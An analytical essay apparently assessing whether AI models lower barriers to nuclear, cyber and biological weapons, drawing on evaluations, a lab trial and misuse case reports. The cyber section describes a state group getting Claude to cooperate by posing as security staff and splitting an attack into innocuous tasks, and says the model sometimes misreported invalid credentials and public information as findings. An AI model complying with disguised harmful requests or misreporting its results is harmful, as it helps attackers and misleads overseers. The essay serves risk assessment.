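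A language model that draws on a vast body of published work could combine it in the same way. Zhang and Henderson think a model that produced bomb instructions might well break the Act, and that the weights of an open-weight model could count as "born secret" if users could extract such information from them. Still, secrecy about design looks like the weakest part of the system, since Dobson and Selden designed a bomb without using classified information.

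*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), by the nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp, is the most serious challenge to premise 1, at least for states. It argues that nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium, without foreign help or any material that export controls could block. It also argues that a secret centrifuge plant is enormously difficult to detect. The evidence is the history of centrifuge development in some twenty countries, along with once-secret American and British government studies. By Kemp's count, as reported in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 countries acquired centrifuges using minimal technical and human resources of a kind that many or most developing countries could now assemble.

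Kemp's explanation is that the machine stayed the same while the world's workshops improved. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview about the article, he says the technological barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Joy had allowed for this kind of erosion with the phrase "at least for a time". In Kemp's view, the one hard part left is knowing how to run a research and development programme. He says domestic political and bureaucratic institutions held back Libya, and possibly Iraq.

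His argument is consistent with his earlier statement, with Wood and Glaser, that producing fissile material is the hardest step, because most governments could still manage the hardest step. It does not extend to a terrorist cell, which has no national industry to draw on. The history of centrifuge technology gives some reason to doubt the argument. Wood and colleagues trace the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. If states can build centrifuges without help, it is odd that these four determined states went to the trouble of acquiring foreign technology. They may have wanted to save time, in which case export controls can still delay a bomb even where they cannot prevent one.

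If many states could build a bomb, something other than technical difficulty must explain why only nine have one. Robichaud argues that the great majority weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it. Forecasters in the early nuclear age expected more states to build one. In February 1963 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. Of the eight, China and Israel had done so by then, and Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did. About two dozen countries today keep some ability to build a weapon as a hedge. Kemp agrees that most capable states have stopped short of building a bomb, and thinks they usually valued good relations with the United States and other countries more.

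Choice and difficulty overlap as explanations, because difficulty affects what governments choose. A government that gives up the bomb because it would take ten years, cost billions and bring sanctions has made a choice, but one shaped by the difficulty and the sanctions. Robichaud credits security guarantees, inspections, the threat of force and a growing norm against the bomb together with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, and no one can rerun history without one of them to see how much it mattered. The record does rule out the simple version of the nuclear comparison, in which physics alone has kept the number of nuclear states at nine.

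### What an AI model could change

A model's advice might help someone steal fissile material, even though it does not produce any. In the earlier formula, that help would raise m as well as the chance of completing the technical work.

In the invented nuclear case, lifting the restriction only doubled the chance of success, from about 3 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000. If the model also made getting the material ten times as likely, with the other figures unchanged, the chance would rise tenfold, from about 6 in 100,000 to 60 in 100,000. Advice about getting past guards would therefore add far more danger than advice about building bombs, although more than 99.9% of attempts would still fail.

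Case Lackner and Kara concentrate on this possibility. Their paper came out of meetings in July and October 2025 between AI developers and nuclear security experts, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The experts' main concern was that a model could quickly collect and analyse public documents about nuclear facilities, which are too numerous and technical for most people to use. They expected models to help more with choosing a target and planning an attack than with carrying it out, since at the most dangerous sites an attacker would probably still have to get in physically. Some doubted that the newest models added much, because software could already sift large amounts of data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) also warns that models may help malicious actors overcome physical, technical or logistical barriers to acquiring nuclear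 material. No published trial has yet tested these informed opinions.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that language models may stand in for scarce specialists and help a government hide its work. Inspectors have long focused on the production of fissile material because enrichment and reprocessing give off detectable traces or need large plants, while the final assembly of a weapon can happen in a small laboratory. If AI helped only with assembly, inspectors could still look for signs of fissile material production. Allison and Herzog worry more about AI advice combined with 3D printing, which might let a state make parts for its enrichment plants at home and so avoid export controls. Case Lackner and Kara add that a model could help someone pose as a trusted supplier. AI also helps with detection, since governments already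 use pattern-recognition software to look for illicit purchases in trade and shipping records.

Allison and Herzog express the contest as a difference between two scores:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

RAI stands for Relative Advantage Index. P(t) measures how well states seeking the bomb can avoid detection at time t, and D(t) measures how well the world can detect them. The model starts P at 20 and D at 50, so detection leads by 30 points. P then grows along an S-shaped curve driven by commercial AI, while D rises in steps, usually after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

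The conclusion depends heavily on growth rates that nobody has measured. If D stayed at 50 and P doubled every year, P would overtake D in about 16 months. If P grew by 10% a year, it would take nearly ten years. Allison and Herzog rightly present the index as an aid to thinking, not a forecast.

Allison and Herzog also report an objection from Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they have in the past. They reply that general-purpose AI is already in wide commercial use, so most states will have people who know how to work with it. This is reasonable for countries with a strong technical workforce, but on Kemp's account such countries could probably build centrifuges anyway. The states with the most to gain would be those like Libya, which struggled to organise a research programme at all, and a model might answer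 their engineers' questions without improving their institutions.

There is little direct evidence of how much language models can help someone build a nuclear weapon. Case Lackner and Kara suggest that AI developers have discussed nuclear weapons less than biological ones because progress seems to need deep expertise and classified information. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tests language models on 151 scenarios, 25 of them about proliferation. It measures which policies the models favour when advising a state, which vary by model and topic. These preferences do not show whether a model could help anyone build a bomb.

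The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's models and listed signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic used the agency's material to train and test a classifier to separate harmful conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of weapons queries in preliminary tests and flagged no harmless ones.

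Those tests used a few hundred artificial prompts, so they do not show how well the classifier would work against a determined actor who disguised the questions or spread them over many accounts. The classifier also protects only the service that runs it, so it does not cover open-weight models. Partly for that reason, Case Lackner and Kara conclude that the people who protect nuclear sites will have to do most of the work of preventing AI-assisted theft or sabotage.

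## Cyberattacks and how much skill a model replaces

Breaking into a company's network requires no scarce material, so the obstacles to an attacker are mostly technical. If premise 2 is true of any serious harm, it should be true of cyberattacks.

An intrusion usually has several stages. The attacker looks for weak points, gets into one machine, steals passwords or other credentials from it, uses them to reach more machines (specialists call this lateral movement), and then copies or destroys data. Free tools have long automated individual stages. Connecting the stages is harder because each decision depends on what the attacker has just found.

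### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to see whether a model could carry out the whole sequence by itself. The goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. The network has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that these steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps fall into nine milestones, so testers can score an attempt that fails partway. The model uses standard security-testing tools and can process up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

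Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the full attack. In AISI's tests, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, which means the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps over all its attempts.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six times in ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three times in ten. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

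With only ten attempts per model, luck may explain part of the rise from three successes to six. Two models that each had a 45% chance of finishing an attempt would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.5 had finished only two of ten attempts in AISI's first report on it, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Models' overall improvement at cyber tasks is clearer. AISI also tests them on shorter tasks, ranked by how long each would take a human expert. In February, it estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The Decoder reports in *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing all 32 steps of The Last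 Ones in AISI's July results.

As with the six-step attack earlier, small gains at each step compound. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of passing each step to complete the attack three times in ten, and a 98.4% chance to complete it six times in ten. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of completed attacks.

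Failed attempts are also cheap. A full-length attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, based on figures in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can fail several times and probably still spend less than 20 hours of an expert's work would cost.

### What changes when someone defends the network

The network in these tests has no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers also start the model inside the network, so it never has to break in. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has gained access to them.

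These omissions matter less than they might seem to, because Premise 2 is about technical difficulty, which doesn't include resistance by defenders. On an undefended network, the best models can now do most of the work that follows the initial break-in. Their success on a network monitored by a security team would depend largely on whether they were detected.

Detection could greatly reduce an attack's chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 32 steps carried an independent 5% chance that someone would notice the attack and stop it. About 19% of attacks would then go unnoticed. A model that completed the attack in six out of ten attempts on the undefended network would complete it in about one out of nine.

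Results from more realistic tests are mixed. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes simulated networks with defensive software on the target machines. Frontier models completed a "non-trivial fraction" of the tasks, and some altered their attack code to get past the software.

The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. On a separate set of evasion tasks, Astra scored 52% and its predecessor 51%. On this evidence, models are improving much faster at finding and exploiting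 flaws than at evasion.

None of these tests measures uplift, because none includes people working without a model. Specialists prepared each test, gave the model its tools and told it what to attack. A novice would have to do this work, though free attack frameworks now automate part of it. The novice would also need an equally capable model that didn't refuse to help. In AISI's July tests, open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

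### The accounts Anthropic banned

We can learn more about who seeks this help from records of real misuse. For *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score out of 100.

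Guru and colleagues calculate the score by adding three parts. Up to 35 points are for the person behind the account, including their intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more are for how far the model could enable the harm and how the person was using it, with programming agents and automated access scoring highest. The last 30 are for actual or potential impact.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Most users wanted help with preparation. Guru and colleagues found that 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, usually malware, and 84% used it to get round defences. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement inside a victim's network. Their average score was 56, compared with 47 for all accounts. During the year, requests shifted slightly from building tools to working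 inside networks the attacker had already entered.

Guru and colleagues' finding on skill bears most directly on premise 2. They removed assessed technical skill from the score and found that its correlation with the rest was only 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in assessed skill therefore account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. If only experts could do dangerous things with a model, the correlation should be higher.

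But a weak correlation can also come from poor measurement. Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and tool use, and random errors in those grades would pull the correlation towards zero. An expert who delegates only tedious work may show few signs of expertise.

The rest of the score does not measure success either. Guru and colleagues add the parts instead of multiplying them so that someone who builds working malware still gets a meaningful score even if no victim is known. They acknowledge that the score does not predict whether an attack will work. An incompetent attacker who makes alarming requests could therefore outscore a competent one who asks the model for little.

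The rise from 33% to 56% has similar problems. Investigators chose the 832 accounts because there was enough detail to analyse them, so they are not a random sample even of the accounts Anthropic banned. Attackers who escaped notice or used another company's model are missing. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the increase. Newer models could also have contributed, since part of the score depends on what the model can do. Anthropic also designed the score itself and applied it to its own customers.

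The study is good evidence that people with a wide range of assessed skill use models for dangerous cyber work, but much weaker evidence of how much the models improved their results.

### Who did the work in three campaigns

Individual cases show more clearly how attackers and models divide the work. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic made the case public that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which confirms a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work independently.

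The human operators chose the targets and built the system that coordinated many copies of Claude. They got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. They decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its plan. The operators had to check Claude's claims because it sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

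The campaign is strong evidence that a model can replace labour, but weaker evidence that it can replace skill. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so it presumably already had capable hackers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes a more varied group of people. One was a French-speaking political activist who worked alone in the spring of 2026, targeted 42 entities, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. With Claude's help, the activist developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in a common website system and used it successfully against at least four sites. The activist also built a search service, filled it with tens of millions of leaked and stolen records, and published it so that anyone could search by name for people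 linked to a political movement.

The activist set the goals and assigned work to the model's sub-agents, which searched for weaknesses, reviewed code and checked one another's findings. Anthropic presents this as a case of AI turning a low-level activist into a serious threat, but gives no estimate of what the activist could have done without AI. The activist ran the whole operation on stolen access credentials, rotating them to blend in with their owners' traffic, which seems more like the work of a trained person than a novice.

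Another case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to release it unless paid. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customer organisations, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. Anthropic found that operators in these campaigns often did not understand the networks they were stealing from. They gave the model a general goal, and it examined the network, wrote and ran programs, and continued until it had finished.

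This is the best evidence in the three cases that a model can replace skill, because the attackers were completing work they could not fully follow. They still needed access, usually through stolen credentials, and some tricked employees by phone or email to get it. Anthropic says that across its cyber cases, people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money.

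Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and it warns that they are not typical misuse. They probably overstate what most attackers achieve with a model. However, the attackers in the cyber cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used a Mythos-class model, the kind that completed AISI's simulated attack.

### Could the attackers have managed without a model?

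Attackers had cheap tools long before language models existed. The Chinese group relied overwhelmingly on free security-testing software, and Anthropic acknowledges that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. An attacker without a model may therefore have a reasonable chance of success against a poorly protected target.

The earlier invented cyber case put that chance, k0, at 2%. If it were 30%, with the other figures unchanged, removing the access restriction would raise the chance of success from 33% to 90%, a factor of 2.7 compared with 14 in the original example. Cheap tools make the model matter less, but the gain from access is still large.

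The formula also leaves out how many more attempts a model lets an attacker make, because it gives the chance of success for a single attempt. Suppose a skilled attacker works 40 hours a week, spends 20 hours on each target and succeeds half the time. The attacker makes two attempts a week and succeeds once. With a model that needs half an hour of supervision per target and succeeds only 10% of the time, the same attacker could make 80 attempts a week and succeed eight times. The model would increase the damage eightfold even though it is much less skilled than the attacker.

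Anthropic reports a change of this kind, with breaches that took two to three hours and single operators who handled dozens of victims in parallel. It argues that cheaper labour makes it worthwhile to attack targets that previously weren't worth the effort. An organised group or a state can gain a great deal from this even if it learns nothing from the model.

A company's threat report cannot show how much of this the model caused, because it doesn't compare the attackers with similar ones who worked without a model. Bengio and colleagues note that such reports rarely allow confident attribution. For example, attacks may appear to be increasing because detection has improved. In February 2026 they judged that AI's contribution to the growth in data theft appeared limited and was probably secondary to other factors, though they thought some attackers probably wouldn't have acted without it.

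Part of that assessment is now out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that models could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks, but Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32 steps two months later. Their point about cause and effect still stands. A trial in which novices attacked the same simulated network, half with a model and half without, would be far more informative about uplift than another threat report.

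The evidence so far supports premise 2 for weakly defended networks, though it is stronger for models replacing labour than for models replacing skill. It also counts against premise 3, because every attacker in these cases got help from a closed model with safeguards.

### Defenders use the same models

A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the system's owner. When AISI ran several frontier models against its own systems, each found problems worth fixing. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), published jointly by the UK's science ministry (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes how the government is exploring the same approach across its departments.

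Bengio and colleagues cite two examples as evidence of how good models have become at finding software flaws. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, along with others that they had not planted. Google's Big Sleep agent helped to identify a critical flaw in a widely used database engine.

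After a flaw is found, someone still has to write and test a patch, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. An attacker may need only one unpatched machine. Bengio and colleagues also point out that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality, whereas attackers can use whatever works.

Models also seem less useful for spotting intruders than for finding flaws. The security company Simbian gave several models records of real attacks and asked them to find the attackers. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 46%, below the 50% pass mark, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models*. Simbian designed the test and set the pass mark, and newer models may do better.

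Attackers are also using models to avoid detection. In a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted, AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware. If they did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer recognised. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognise a tool, because attackers had to make another by hand.

Guru and colleagues expect capable models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition. That is possible, since attackers cannot exploit a flaw that a developer fixes before release. But Guru and colleagues work for a company that sells these models, and the evidence so far does not show which side is gaining more.

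Access restrictions may remain important even if defences improve. If companies fixed all the easy flaws, an attacker with only free tools would have few ways in, while one with a capable model might still find some. Both k0 and k1 would fall, but the gap between them could grow. Restrictions that also applied to defenders would slow the repairs, which is one reason developers give vetted security workers capabilities they withhold from others.

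### From intrusion to mass harm

The attackers in Anthropic's cases stole data, extorted money and exposed people's political views. These harms are serious, but very different from the destruction of a city.

Attacks on industrial equipment could come closer to causing mass harm. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so AISI could not tell how well it would handle the industrial ones. The newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts, which suggests that industrial controls are not a reliable barrier by themselves. But nobody was defending that simulation either, and a model that can complete it may not be able to cause lasting damage at a real plant, where engineers can intervene and equipment may have separate safety systems.

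The real cases contain little evidence of physical danger. At one energy company, Anthropic reports only a claim by the ShinyHunters affiliates that they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. More automation also does not necessarily mean more harm, since a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises that Anthropic describes.

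## Biological weapons, where advice meets laboratory work

Unlike a cyberattack, a biological weapon requires someone to grow living material in a laboratory, where a model can usually only give advice. Premise 2 therefore holds for biology only if the advice is good and a person with little training can act on it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can greatly speed up their development, whereas nuclear weapons depend more on access to material. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that cheaper made-to-order DNA, standard kits and common equipment have lowered the material barrier in biology. If so, much of the remaining protection comes from potential attackers' lack of skill, and the dispute is over how much of the missing skill a model can supply.

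### Recipes that did not travel

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that past biological weapons programmes struggled mostly because they lacked tacit knowledge and could not fit the stages of the work together. According to the paper, technology was never the main obstacle, although people have predicted since the 1980s that one new technology after another would let untrained people make these weapons.

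Her main evidence comes from the Soviet Union. A Russian institute designed anthrax and smallpox weapons, and other plants were supposed to produce them. The plants received extensive protocols and samples, but their staff could not make either weapon until the designers came to help in person. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, producing the anthrax weapon took five years. Visiting scientists filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, but adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

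Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks a chatbot could supply only a small part of what the staff at Stepnogorsk lacked. Some tacit knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not realise that one of their habits is essential to an experiment, and some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up. She also argues that a user without basic competence cannot tell when a model's instructions are wrong. More accurate models would reduce that problem, but they would do little to supply knowledge that nobody can put into words.

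In the early 1990s, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, made the best-known attempt by a non-state group to use biological weapons. The cult had money, premises and members with scientific training. It released biological material in and around Tokyo several times, with no known deaths. Its chemical weapons did kill people, most notoriously in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin.

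Aum's failure fits the tacit-knowledge argument, since money and textbooks did not give the cult a working biological weapon. But unsuitable starting material, bad management and fear of the police may also have contributed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself cites Aum, along with Iraq and the Soviet Union, as evidence that the mere threat of an inspection or police activity can make a programme stop work, move its equipment or destroy its stocks. Aum also had no AI model to consult, so its failure is better evidence about k0, the chance of completing the work without a model, than about k1, the chance with one.

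The Soviet case has a different limitation, because Stepnogorsk was an industrial plant that had to make a weapon in quantity and to a military standard. A terrorist might settle for much less, as with a crude nuclear device, particularly if the agent is contagious and spreads by itself after release.

### SecureBio's reply

SecureBio, a non-profit, builds tests of what AI models know about biology. Scientists there think biosecurity experts rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn.

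Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure in order, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They accept that this kind of expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to misuse does not require it.

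To show how common basic skills are, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, a yearly competition in engineering biological systems. These figures are better evidence of how many people already have laboratory skills than of how fast a novice could acquire them alone. Someone with a biology degree has usually had teachers to correct mistakes, while an attacker working in secret would have to do without them.

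The argument depends mostly on the claim that the simplest route needs only basic skills, which outsiders cannot easily check because a public demonstration would be dangerous. The claim also covers only laboratory work. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera lists sourcing, stabilising, testing and deploying an agent among the other difficult steps, and thinks AI helps substantially only with sourcing.

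Revill and Jefferson take a middle position. They argue that information and communications technology has already weakened part of the barrier by contributing to the "partial erosion" of some aspects of tacit knowledge. A video can show how a healthy sample looks or how to hold an instrument, which written instructions convey badly. An experiment can measure whether a language model adds much to what a novice can get from videos.

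### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest experiment of this kind from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

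The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They knew what to produce but not how, and they had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than how well their safeguards worked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

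Three of the five tasks made up what Hong and colleagues called the core sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus that cannot copy itself unaided. The sequence stands in for the work of making a virus from its genetic code.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task and for the whole sequence.

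| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group and four in the model group completed the core sequence, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. None of the differences on single tasks was statistically significant either, though cell culture came close (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the model group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, a statistically significant difference. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

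Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore slightly reduce the chance of success, leave it unchanged, or multiply it by up to about 2.6. For completing the core sequence, the estimate was 1.3, with a similarly wide interval.

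The model group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a few persistent people can raise the figures for a whole series of steps. Still, the pattern suggests that models helped people start and get further, even when they did not finish.

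The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. Before it began, the researchers assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish. Subject experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore good evidence against the large effect the forecasters expected, but weak evidence that there was no effect.

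The table also suggests that differences between people mattered more than which tool they used. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, so completing the sequence meant succeeding at both cloning and virus production. If success at these two tasks had been unrelated, about 2% of the internet group (18% × 12%) and 3% of the model group (16% × 18%) would have completed the sequence. The actual rates were two to three times as high, because the same people tended to succeed at both. This is a rough observation, since only nine people finished, but it fits the earlier point that a few people can be good at everything even when the average is low.

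The internet group's results are as informative about the dispute over tacit knowledge as the comparison between groups. Within eight weeks, more than half of its members learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher or a model. Experts had expected this task to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a practised eye, so the result supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. But fewer than one person in fourteen completed the whole sequence, which supports the sceptics on longer projects.

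The trial was easier than a real attempt in that the laboratory was already set up, the materials were provided, and the researchers had simplified the cloning task. In the earlier formula, m was 1 for everyone. The trial was also harder in that participants could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks. A determined actor could do all three, though asking for help would risk detection.

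An earlier trial, in 2024, had also found no uplift. Anthropic had eight people carry out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people think. The trial was too small and the procedures too simple to show much more.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

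The Active Site result may mean that the models gave good advice but the novices lacked the skill to use it. If so, better models would change little. The cloning task can help test this explanation because participants had to plan on a computer before starting any lab work. They chose pieces of DNA from a supply of 17 and a method for joining them. A model with enough information should be able to help with both choices.

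The original records seemed to show that people struggled with the laboratory work rather than the planning. Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requests included the right pieces. Only 12 people went on to make the correct products. On these figures, about four in five people who requested the right pieces failed in the laboratory.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The work was a collaboration between SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that many participants had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 participants used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked.

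The success rate in the laboratory could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). More people failed at the planning stage (31) than failed with a workable plan (17). In the transcripts, the models often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models frequently generated wrong sequences and materials for this task, and Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

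Bad advice, which a better model could correct, may therefore explain much of the null result. As a rough estimate, if all 60 people had had a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with the 18% of the internet group who did.

That calculation may overstate how much the models could help, because people who worked out the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench. If so, the others would have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with the right plan. The figures of 29 and 12 also don't show how many people in the internet group had a workable plan. That group completed the task slightly more often without any model, so bad planning may have been common there too.

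Better cloning advice would also have had a limited effect on how many people completed the whole sequence. Only 18% of the model group succeeded at virus production, for which the researchers supplied ready-made DNA, so no more than 18% could have completed all three core tasks even if everyone had succeeded at cloning. To raise that limit, a model would also have to give better help with living cells, where part of the difficulty is noticing what has gone wrong.

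Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found, and that they handle poorly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. This is reasonable, but correct answers to the old questions do not show that a novice would finish the work. Mak also co-wrote SecureBio's argument against the tacit-knowledge barrier, which appeared nine days before the reanalysis, but the recoding is based on notebooks that other researchers could check.

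The way the novices used the models may also have been a problem. In the model group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing sample might have helped a model diagnose what was wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Yet people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so heavier use alone would probably not have solved the problem.

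### Better scores on paper

On computer-based tasks, models help novices much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on questions and programming tasks from eight sets of tests relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models from about the same period as Active Site's were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

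The comparison with experts is less impressive because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no models, whereas the novices had ample time. The study was also small. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the questions, and 47 people with a scientific background typically did one programming task each.

The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that accuracy rose only from about 5 to 17%, so even the novices with models were usually wrong. On a virology test that Hindustan Times describes, novices with models averaged 28% and leading experts 22%. Models working alone scored 55% to 61%, but they were newer than the ones the novices used.

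Zhang and colleagues also found that models alone often outperformed novices using models. In those cases the novices made the results worse, perhaps by asking poor questions or overruling good answers. This gap could close as people get used to the tools, even if the models don't improve. A novice taking a written test could close it immediately by copying the model's answer, but a person still has to carry out laboratory work.

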